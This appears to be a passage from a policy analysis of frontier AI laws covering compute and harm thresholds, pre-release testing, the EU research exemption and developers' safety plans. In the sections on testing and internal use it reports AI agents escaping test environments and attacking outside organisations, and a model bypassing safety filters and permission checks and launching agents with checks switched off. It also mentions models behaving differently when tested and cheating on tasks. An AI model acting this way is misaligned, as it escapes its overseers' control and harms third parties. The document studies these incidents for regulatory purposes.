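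### Small models and dangerous ones

Governor Newsom's objection that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous is strongest for biology. Bommasani and colleagues note that different types of models use vastly different amounts of compute. Biden's order allowed for this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. The state laws have no equivalent. SB 53 covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for general use, so it would exclude a specialised biological model of any size.

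The objection is weaker when the danger is a model guiding a novice through a whole attack. That takes broad knowledge and the ability to answer unexpected questions, which general-purpose models have and molecule-design tools lack. The two kinds of model may also be more dangerous together, since RAND found that AI agents could carry out the first steps of operating specialised biology software. If they were used together, the state laws would apply to at most one of them.

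Capability is an imperfect guide to danger among general-purpose models too. Claude Mythos Preview became much better at hacking through general improvements, which supports the premise that danger grows with capability. But the harm a model does also depends on who can get it and whether it refuses dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the risky ones. A criminal might get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses.

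Loss-of-control risk can fall as models become more capable. In Anthropic's escape tests, the most capable of the eight Claude models was the only one that never tried to escape. Its greater ability would matter if it did try, but compute doesn't indicate how likely it is to try.

### Undisclosed figures

Developers can usually estimate a model's compute in advance because they decide its size and the amount of training data, but outsiders often cannot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments rely on developers' self-reported figures and that no government has an independent technical way to check them.

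In May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. All three came out in 2025, and none was still among the most capable models by then. The list did not include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

CSIS concludes that California's requirements would in practice cover only these three models and their two developers. This is probably wrong, because it treats models without a public compute estimate as below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, it grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months. The leading developers have therefore very probably trained other models above the threshold. The law applies to those models even if their compute is not public, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether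 a developer has wrongly treated a model as exempt.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model in December 2026. It is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the original model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The number of training tokens does not seem to be public, so any estimate of the training compute has to cover a range of possible token counts.

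| Training tokens | Estimated compute before post-training | EU threshold (10²⁵) | State threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below | Below |
| 40 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 100 trillion | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 170 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

The lowest figure is the number of tokens Moonshot used for its earlier model, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Even with no more data than that, the extra post-training would very probably put K3.1 Pro above the EU threshold. To pass the American threshold, Moonshot would have needed about ten times as much data or far more post-training. At 40 trillion tokens, for example, post-training would have had to use three times as much compute as the main run. Fortune (2026) quoted Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company could not simply scale up its compute and had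 to focus on efficiency. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably above the EU threshold and below the American one.

Passing the American threshold would not have obliged Moonshot to write a safety plan in 2026 either. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, an article on the company's planned share listing, reports that its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026. Its 2025 revenue was therefore almost certainly below $500 million, so at most it would have had the lighter duties that California places on smaller developers. Its recurring revenue had passed $300 million by mid-June and grew further after the release of K3, so Moonshot could count as a large developer in 2027 if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Investors valued the company at $35 billion in the summer of 2026, which suggests that revenue may be a poor measure of a developer's resources.

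Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, as a precaution, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the model's weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

### The lag of open-weight models

A gap in coverage matters more if open-weight models are close to the frontier. In December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026.

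Estimates of the lag are slightly longer for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured lag between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The difference may be because developers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

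Given these figures, a rule for closed models can achieve only so much on its own. If a covered developer finds a dangerous capability and restricts access to it, an open-weight model with roughly the same capability may follow within three to ten months. The open-weight developer might be below the compute threshold and could not recall the model. The delay helps if others use it to fix software flaws or improve DNA screening, but it is short. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates.

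### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an easily applied first filter to find developers that may need closer scrutiny. *Beyond Training* also describes compute as a useful initial screen but not as a way to govern what happens after training. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds in similar terms.

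This is a good defence of a threshold that triggers inexpensive duties. If a harmless model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, a company that has already spent a great deal on training has to write a document. Such errors are acceptable in a filter, but there needs to be another way to catch the dangerous models it misses. In the EU, the European AI Office can designate smaller models, while the state laws have no such procedure.

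A draft of SB 53 would have required California's Attorney General to propose a solution to the legislature if the office found that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk. The office could not have added those developers to the law without a new statute. The final law left out this procedure, which CSIS considers slower than the EU's but more democratic.

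Legislators can also revise the threshold, but they have reasons to move it in both directions. If models above 10²⁶ operations cause no serious incidents for a long time, raising the threshold would spare developers needless work. But as efficiency improves, smaller models gain abilities that once required large ones, which is a reason to lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability tests to recalibrate the threshold over time. This would give the threshold the empirical basis it now lacks, provided the tests were good enough. It would also bring the law closer to the companies' own safety plans, which use capability thresholds.

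### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The harm thresholds have no more scientific support than the compute thresholds. SB 53's final text lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 50, and New York, Illinois and the earlier Massachusetts bill adopted the new number, but the laws contain no explanation of the change.

The casualty and damage thresholds are roughly consistent with each other. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, 50 deaths correspond to about $650 million and 100 deaths to about $1.3 billion, so the billion-dollar damage threshold falls between them. This consistency does not explain why a catastrophe should start at a billion dollars.

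Halving the casualty threshold probably makes little difference to what developers do before release, because no test can distinguish a model that might contribute to 60 casualties from one that might contribute to 110. The threshold matters more after an incident, when somebody can count the victims. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer than 50 people, so a similar attack would meet the threshold only because the laws also count serious injuries.

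The requirement that harm come from a single incident may exclude more than the casualty threshold does. If a model helped with 30 separate attacks that each killed or seriously injured 40 people, this might not meet the legal definition of catastrophic risk, despite the 1,200 victims.

A high threshold is easier to defend for expensive precautions than for cheap ones. For the hypothetical $10 million precaution, the break-even probability is ten times as high for a $100 million loss as for a $1 billion one. This is a reason to reserve costly measures for very large harms, but reporting rules can still reasonably cover smaller incidents, since reports cost little and these incidents may give warning of larger ones.

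The same numbers became much more controversial in October 2026, when Politico reported that Anthropic had given members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal bill. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to suspend the release or use of a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm above either of the state laws' limits. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model under the bill, which would also override some state requirements.

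Critics accused Anthropic of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. This is a weak objection to having a threshold at all, because every law about large disasters has to set one, and other laws can deal with smaller harms. The objection is stronger against this draft, because the threshold would limit the government's power to act. SB 53 uses the 50-person figure to determine which risks a company has to plan for, while the draft would require the government to show a court that a model was likely to exceed that figure soon.

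The word "imminent" may be a greater obstacle than the casualty figure. Researchers cannot yet say how much current models raise the probability of a biological attack, let alone show that one is about to happen. By the time the government had such evidence, a court order might come too late to help, especially if the developer had already released the weights.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and arguably makes it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill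 after a safety backlash*, 2026).

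## Testing before deployment

Developers test frontier models before release to find dangerous abilities while they can still restrict access. The EU's AI Act requires such tests, while the state laws leave them to developers' own plans. Whether testing reduces the danger depends on how often tests miss a dangerous ability and what developers do when they find one.

### Kinds of tests

Besides capability evaluations, developers run several other kinds of test at about the same time, and the names are easy to confuse.

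| Kind of test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How does the model score on a standard set of tasks? | Programming or mathematics problems |
| Capability evaluation | Can the model do a particular dangerous thing? | Planning how to acquire a pathogen |
| Red-teaming | Can people deliberately provoke harmful behaviour? | Experts trying to get help with an attack |
| Test of safeguards | Do refusals and filters hold when people try to get around them? | Disguised requests for forbidden information |
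| Test of tendencies | Does the model misbehave when it has the chance? | Tasks that a model can finish only by breaking a rule |

Benchmarks, capability evaluations and red-teaming overlap. Developers use the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark, as a capability evaluation, and experts often measure a model's abilities by red-teaming a version without safeguards.

Testers should still measure ability and safeguards separately. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will fail a virology test however much it knows, so its score won't show what a user could learn by getting around the refusals. Ability also differs from tendency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model's success at a task does little to predict when it will attempt that task or how reliably it will succeed.

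### A pre-release assessment in 2026

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on biology and hacking, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. The system card, a report that the company publishes with each release, describes how it assessed the risk of chemical and biological weapons:

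1. Anthropic's safety plan defines two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can take the place of the rare experts who could develop a new weapon.
2. During training, the company saved several copies of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals can make a model look less able than it is.
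3. Experts and non-experts worked through attack scenarios with the model. The experts rated its help from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plans from 0 to 3.
4. The company ran three automated tests related to the lower threshold and two related to the higher one.
5. Outside testers examined other dangers. METR, for example, assessed whether the model could greatly speed up AI research.
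6. Anthropic compared the results with its thresholds and chose safeguards for each form of the model.

The automated tests for the lower threshold had marks above which Anthropic considered a result notable.

| Test | Mark for a notable result | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
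| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | All five criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | All five met for 1 of 10 |

Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the lower threshold and, as with earlier models, treated it as if it had. It decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agreed with this decision but found the evidence thin. Perhaps fewer than ten experts had taken part, and only three had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero.

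### The argument for testing

The case for requiring such assessments rests on four premises:

1. The dangerous ability exists before release.
2. A test can bring it out.
3. The test measures the ability that matters.
4. A bad result changes what the developer does.

If any of them is false, a developer can carry out every required test and still release a dangerous model without adequate protection.

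### Abilities that emerge after release

People can find ways to do more with a model after training ends, even though its knowledge is mostly fixed by then. They can connect it to new tools, let it work for longer or, if its weights are open, train it further. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR research in which the choice of tools and instructions made a much larger difference on some tasks than the model version did. A tool released six months after a model may therefore add more to its abilities than the next version would.

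Developers cannot test a model with tools that do not exist yet, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may later fail. Repeated testing would partly remedy this. The Massachusetts Senate voted for tests every four months, which could detect abilities a model had gained since its release, and its developer could then tighten the safeguards. This remedy does not work for open-weight models once others have downloaded them, so *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that their developers do their most thorough testing before release.

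### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. If testers do this badly, the model scores below its real ability.

One of the tests for Anthropic's higher threshold may have had this problem. It compared the model with 57 skilled people at designing RNA sequences. Each person had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. *Review of the CB risk determination* puts the price of those tokens at $50, compared with about $150 to $250 for an hour of a researcher's time. It argues that the model might have done better with a larger budget, and asks Anthropic to publish how the score changes as the budget grows.

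Refusals also lowered the scores. The final version of Mythos 5.1 sometimes refused to take part in the weapons tests, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused, but the company judged that this did not affect its conclusions. Results also depended on the user. Red-teamers who knew how to challenge the model's suggestions caught its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. A test with inexperienced users may therefore show what most users could achieve but understate what a skilled user could.

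Outside testers have less time and information than the developer. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days for its assessment. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

Models also sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently.

For these reasons, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* treats the result of a capability evaluation as a lower bound. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may only have needed a better tester. James Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". However, *How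 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty and are not evidence of a hidden ability.

### Validity and saturation

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Validity is a problem for tests of weapons-related ability because the real task is illegal and dangerous, so developers have to use substitutes.

One example is Anthropic's DNA-screening test, in which an automated grader checks whether the model's designs would evade screening and still work. Anthropic acknowledges that the grader may reject some designs that would work and accept others that would not, and it plans to stop using the test. The model scored low, but these possible errors make any score weak evidence of whether it is dangerous.

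An exercise on the higher threshold used a defensive task instead. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best team without a plant-disease expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the model had largely made up for the missing expertise on this task, but still concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts behind a new weapon. Both conclusions can be right because protecting crops differs from designing a weapon, but that difference also limits what the exercise can show about weapons.

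Tests also involve assumptions about the attacker. James Zhang argues that developers often leave these assumptions vague, even though a test that simulates a lone novice with a month may show little about what a trained group could do in a year. He proposes that developers specify the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time before testing, much as medical researchers register their methods before a trial.

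A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or show the upper limit of their abilities. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the test can no longer show how close a model is to expert level. METR (2026) ran an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find the limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread some subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR added that a more confident judgement would require more time, tests and information.

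### From result to decision

An accurate test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. Some developers have done so. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI paused work on Astra after the model crossed a threshold for hacking.

The tests on Mythos 5.1 had less influence because Anthropic had already decided to treat models of this strength as past the lower weapons threshold. The high virology scores therefore did not change the safeguards. This cautious policy makes the accuracy of those tests less important, because the safeguards apply either way. The decision then depends on whether the safeguards work, which is tested separately.

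A test result can also reach a threshold without triggering any action. In a test of the model's ability to run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but they would have applied equally to a reassuring one. If developers may discount a test after seeing the result, its effect on their decisions depends on their judgement.

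Events outside the tests sometimes affect a developer's risk estimate more than the test results do. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because the break-ins during hacking tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic kept that estimate when it assessed Mythos 5.1 the following month.

### What a pass means

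A hypothetical example shows how much a test's weaknesses affect the meaning of a pass. Suppose that 10% of new models have a certain dangerous ability. A test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it, which is its sensitivity, and correctly clears 95% of those that do not, which is its specificity. The probability that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

*P*(dangerous | pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

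where *p* is the share of models with the ability, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. With these figures, it is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855), or about 2.3%. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 models, and repeats the calculation for a test with a sensitivity of only 40%.

| Out of 1,000 models | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and the test detects it | 80 | 40 |
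| Dangerous, but passes | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless, and passes | 855 | 855 |
| Harmless, but fails | 45 | 45 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Chance that a model that failed is dangerous | 64% | 47% |

A pass on the better test lowers the probability of danger from 10% to less than 2.5%, while a pass on the weaker test lowers it only to about 7%. Weak elicitation reduces a test's sensitivity, which moves it from the first column towards the second. Sensitivity is very hard to measure for weapons-related abilities, because researchers would need a set of models that they already knew had the ability.

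Showing that a failure is rare takes many test runs. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without breaking out of its environment. If its real failure rate per run is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million runs. The upper limit after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*, so a developer would need about three million clean runs to establish a rate below one in a million.

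The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. If testers run 50 scenarios 20 times each, and an agent's failures depend entirely on the scenario, the 1,000 runs count as only 50, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6%.

### The case for imperfect tests

Defenders of testing can accept all of this and still argue that a decision made with a flawed test is usually better than one made without any. Suppose that in the same example a developer would add expensive safeguards only if a model had at least a 30% chance of being dangerous. Without a test, every model has a 10% chance, so the developer never adds them. With the weaker test, the developer adds them to the 85 models that fail, which include 40 of the 100 dangerous ones. With the better test, 80 of the dangerous models get safeguards.

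This benefit depends on the developer not treating a pass as proof that a model is safe. If the developer already had the safeguards in place and removed them from every model that passed the weaker test, 60 dangerous models would be left unprotected. Imperfect tests are therefore more useful for deciding when to add safeguards than when to remove them.

Some evidence suggests that better tests can predict real behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an existing model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared this predicted rate with the new model's actual behaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

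The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before worked about as well overall.

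The largest error was in predicting a form of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At the actual rate, a test with 1,000 conversations would have had a 70% chance of containing no cases. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the software the model used after release, which engineers may be able to fix.

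The study measured fairly ordinary misbehaviour in everyday conversations. Such a sample is unlikely to include anyone planning a biological attack, so the method cannot replace capability evaluations. The study does suggest that testing can improve, and that developers can find out whether a test works by recording their predictions before release and checking them afterwards. They cannot check predictions about catastrophes this way, because there are no catastrophes to compare them with.

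### Release as the wrong moment

Most of the legal duties to assess a model take effect when a developer releases it. Harm can also come earlier or later.

| Stage | How harm could arise | Whether a test just before release helps |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Somebody steals the weights, or an agent misuses its tools while practising | No |
| Testing | An agent breaks out of the test environment | No |
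| Internal use | A model with access to the company's systems misbehaves | No |
| Public release | Users get help with an attack | Yes |
| After release | New tools or further training add abilities | Only if the developer repeats the test |

The break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations in 2026 all happened during tests, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release. A rule that takes effect at release would not have applied to that model. Bengio and colleagues also note that testing for some dangerous abilities may require a model to do dangerous things, such as certain tasks in weapons development. Laws that require testing therefore also need to require that the tests be isolated.

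Companies also use models for real work before releasing them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model helped the company's engineers move software between systems during testing, before its release on 9 November. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on an early version by 23 September, almost seven weeks before release. This gave Anthropic time to act on them before the public got access, but not necessarily before its own staff started using the model.

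Internal use of Mythos 5.1 had already produced minor problems. Anthropic's monitoring found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with the checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies, and Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish users' tasks. An outside tester also saw it use a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach.

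Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before staff start using a new model. California and New York also require reports on risks from internal use, but they let developers decide whether to test a model before their own employees get access.

An earlier testing deadline would not suit every threat. Novices cannot use a closed model for a biological attack until they have access to it, so testing before release is early enough. For loss of control, testing is needed before a model first gets powerful tools or access to important systems. At the start of training there is no finished model to test, so a rule that applied then would have to rely on tests of intermediate versions or, like the vetoed SB 1047, on precautions that do not depend on test results.

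### The EU's research exemption

In 2026 this question of timing became a legal dispute in Europe. Euronews reported that October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). But Article 2(8) of the AI Act, quoted by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market or enters service.

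Lawyers argue that this exemption puts the tests beyond the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The law's structure partly supports them. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment when something enters the market, and sees no consensus on how it applies to models still in testing. The AI Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, but these powers have little effect on a model that is not on the market.

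The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This is hard to reconcile with a complete exemption for everything before release. One possible reading is that the duty applies to a developer once its model is on the market, and then also covers how it managed the risks beforehand. A model that never reaches the market would still be exempt under that reading.

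Some other provisions could narrow the exemption:

- It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this means temporary tests outside the laboratory with human participants and prior approval. An accidental connection to the internet does not fit this description well.
- Apollo Research interprets the exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. A model that staff already use for ordinary work might then be subject to the Act, although Apollo Research considers the position of general-purpose models uncertain.
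- A recital to the Act, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, specifies that AI systems used to carry out research generally remain subject to the law, unless developers built them solely for scientific research.

The exemption also covers only what happens before a model is on the market. A few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so the exemption may not protect OpenAI for what those agents did.

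Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December 2026 the Commission had requested information from both companies and was assessing their replies. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. If the Commission adopts this view and a company challenges it, the courts may have to decide how far the exemption extends.

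### Duties to test, disclose and pass

A law can require developers to test their models, to publish the tests, or to keep a model off the market unless it passes, and these duties need different evidence.

| Duty | Example | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| To test | Model evaluation under the EU's AI Act | That tests reveal dangers a developer would otherwise miss or ignore |
| To disclose tests | Published summaries under the three state laws | That outsiders can interpret the results and act on them |
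| To pass a test | None of the enacted laws; an early version of New York's RAISE Act banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk | That the pass mark corresponds to real danger, with known rates of error |

A duty to test needs the least evidence to justify it. Current tests find dangerous abilities, as the results on hacking and virology show, and the leading developers already run them. The duty therefore mostly affects developers that would otherwise skip the tests or do them carelessly. To reduce careless testing, it would have to specify a minimum effort, such as testing a version of the model without safeguards and giving it good tools and enough time.

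Disclosure is useful only if readers can tell a strong test from a weak one. A published "pass" could correspond to either column of the hypothetical table. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish each result as a lower bound, with the conditions under which they obtained it. Anthropic's system card does much of this, so outside reviewers could notice the small token budget and the low number of experts. The state laws require summaries of assessments and their results but do not specify these details.

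A duty to pass demands much more. In the hypothetical example, the law would wrongly block 45 harmless models, more than a third of the 125 that fail the better test, and would let 20 dangerous ones through. It would also give developers a reason to elicit their models' abilities poorly, because a model is more likely to pass a test that does not bring out its full ability. Outside tests are also not always designed to settle whether a model meets a threshold. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days with five tasks, and specified that it was not checking whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

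If laws instead required developers to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they could block nearly every frontier model. James Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, but had released the model anyway. Anthropic also warned that ruling out its next threshold might soon be impossible. A legislature that wanted a pass mark would have to decide how much of this doubt to accept, and current tests cannot provide the error rates needed to decide.

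## Published safety plans

A safety plan sets out what a developer will do if its tests show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar plans, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). A plan reduces risk only if it leads the company to apply protections that it would otherwise have left out or applied too late.

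### The parts of a plan

At its simplest, a safety plan is a set of if-then rules. The company identifies a risk and works out how it would lead to harm. It sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for extra protections, and specifies what those protections are and how well they must work. It also decides what to do if the protections are not ready in time, such as stop training the model or delay its release.

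These choices depend on the company's risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model causes a catastrophe, and estimates the chance at 5% without protections. Its protections must then cut the risk by at least 80%. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can say whether an 80% reduction is enough.

The protections include security measures that keep thieves from copying the model's weights, and refusals, filters and monitoring that make the model harder to misuse. To guard against loss of control, a company also needs evidence that the model will not act against its developer's intentions, or could not do so successfully.

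### Known weapons in Anthropic's plan

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in May 2026. The plan treats known chemical and biological weapons separately from new ones. The threshold for known weapons is significant help to people with basic technical training, and Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it.

For such a model, the plan commits Anthropic to at least a set of protections called ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. They consist of filters, limits on who can use the model, and security for the weights. The policy page that Anthropic (2026) maintains includes a non-binding description, from 2024, of how the company meant to protect its models against misuse:

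1. Most users get the standard filters, while vetted users can get looser ones.
2. Programs called classifiers check each request, and check the reply while the model is still writing it.
3. Slower monitors examine the results afterwards. A small, cheap model can scan them and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. Staff look for new ways around the filters and retrain the classifiers to block them.

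In May 2025, Anthropic changed its safety plan so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic also has to explain its decisions. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that it thinks add significant risk. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and an outside reviewer checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

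The plan says much less about what happens if protections are missing. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even its unconditional commitments. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but does not commit it to pausing. The plan also recommends security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing the weights, but only as a standard for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

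### The case for compulsory plans

The argument for requiring companies to write and publish such plans has four premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than regulators do.
2. Detailed rules written into law would soon be out of date.
3. Publication exposes weak plans.
4. Legal force makes companies do what their plans say.

Other industries have had rules of this type for decades. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when such rules make sense. A regulator can prescribe a method, such as a particular device for cleaning smoke, which works best when companies are alike and their technology is stable. It can instead prescribe a result, such as a limit on emissions, if it can measure the result cheaply. If neither approach is practical, it can require companies to plan.

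Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, because its methods change within months and no regulator can count the catastrophes a developer has prevented. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the approach to AI in general. According to the Society for Risk Analysis's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), they argue that AI is too varied for fixed rules. This argument is less convincing for frontier models, which a few companies build in broadly similar ways.

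A company's superior knowledge helps the public only if the company has reason to use it. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish four situations, depending on whether a company gains from planning and whether it gains from carrying out the plan.

| Planning pays | Carrying out the plan pays | What the law has to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
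| No | No | Both |

The leading AI developers wrote safety plans before any law required them, so they seem to have found planning worthwhile. Carrying out a plan can be much more expensive than writing one if the company has to delay a model. This suggests that the law should focus on making companies keep their promises, as California's does. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that such a rule can discourage companies from planning honestly.

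They illustrate this with a company whose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save it $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so planning is worthwhile if it costs less than that. But there may also be a 10% chance that planning reveals a change that would help only the public, and that the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it. The company would then lose $100,000 on average, even before paying for the planning, so it would be better off not planning.

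Anthropic has said that its earlier plan created a similar incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

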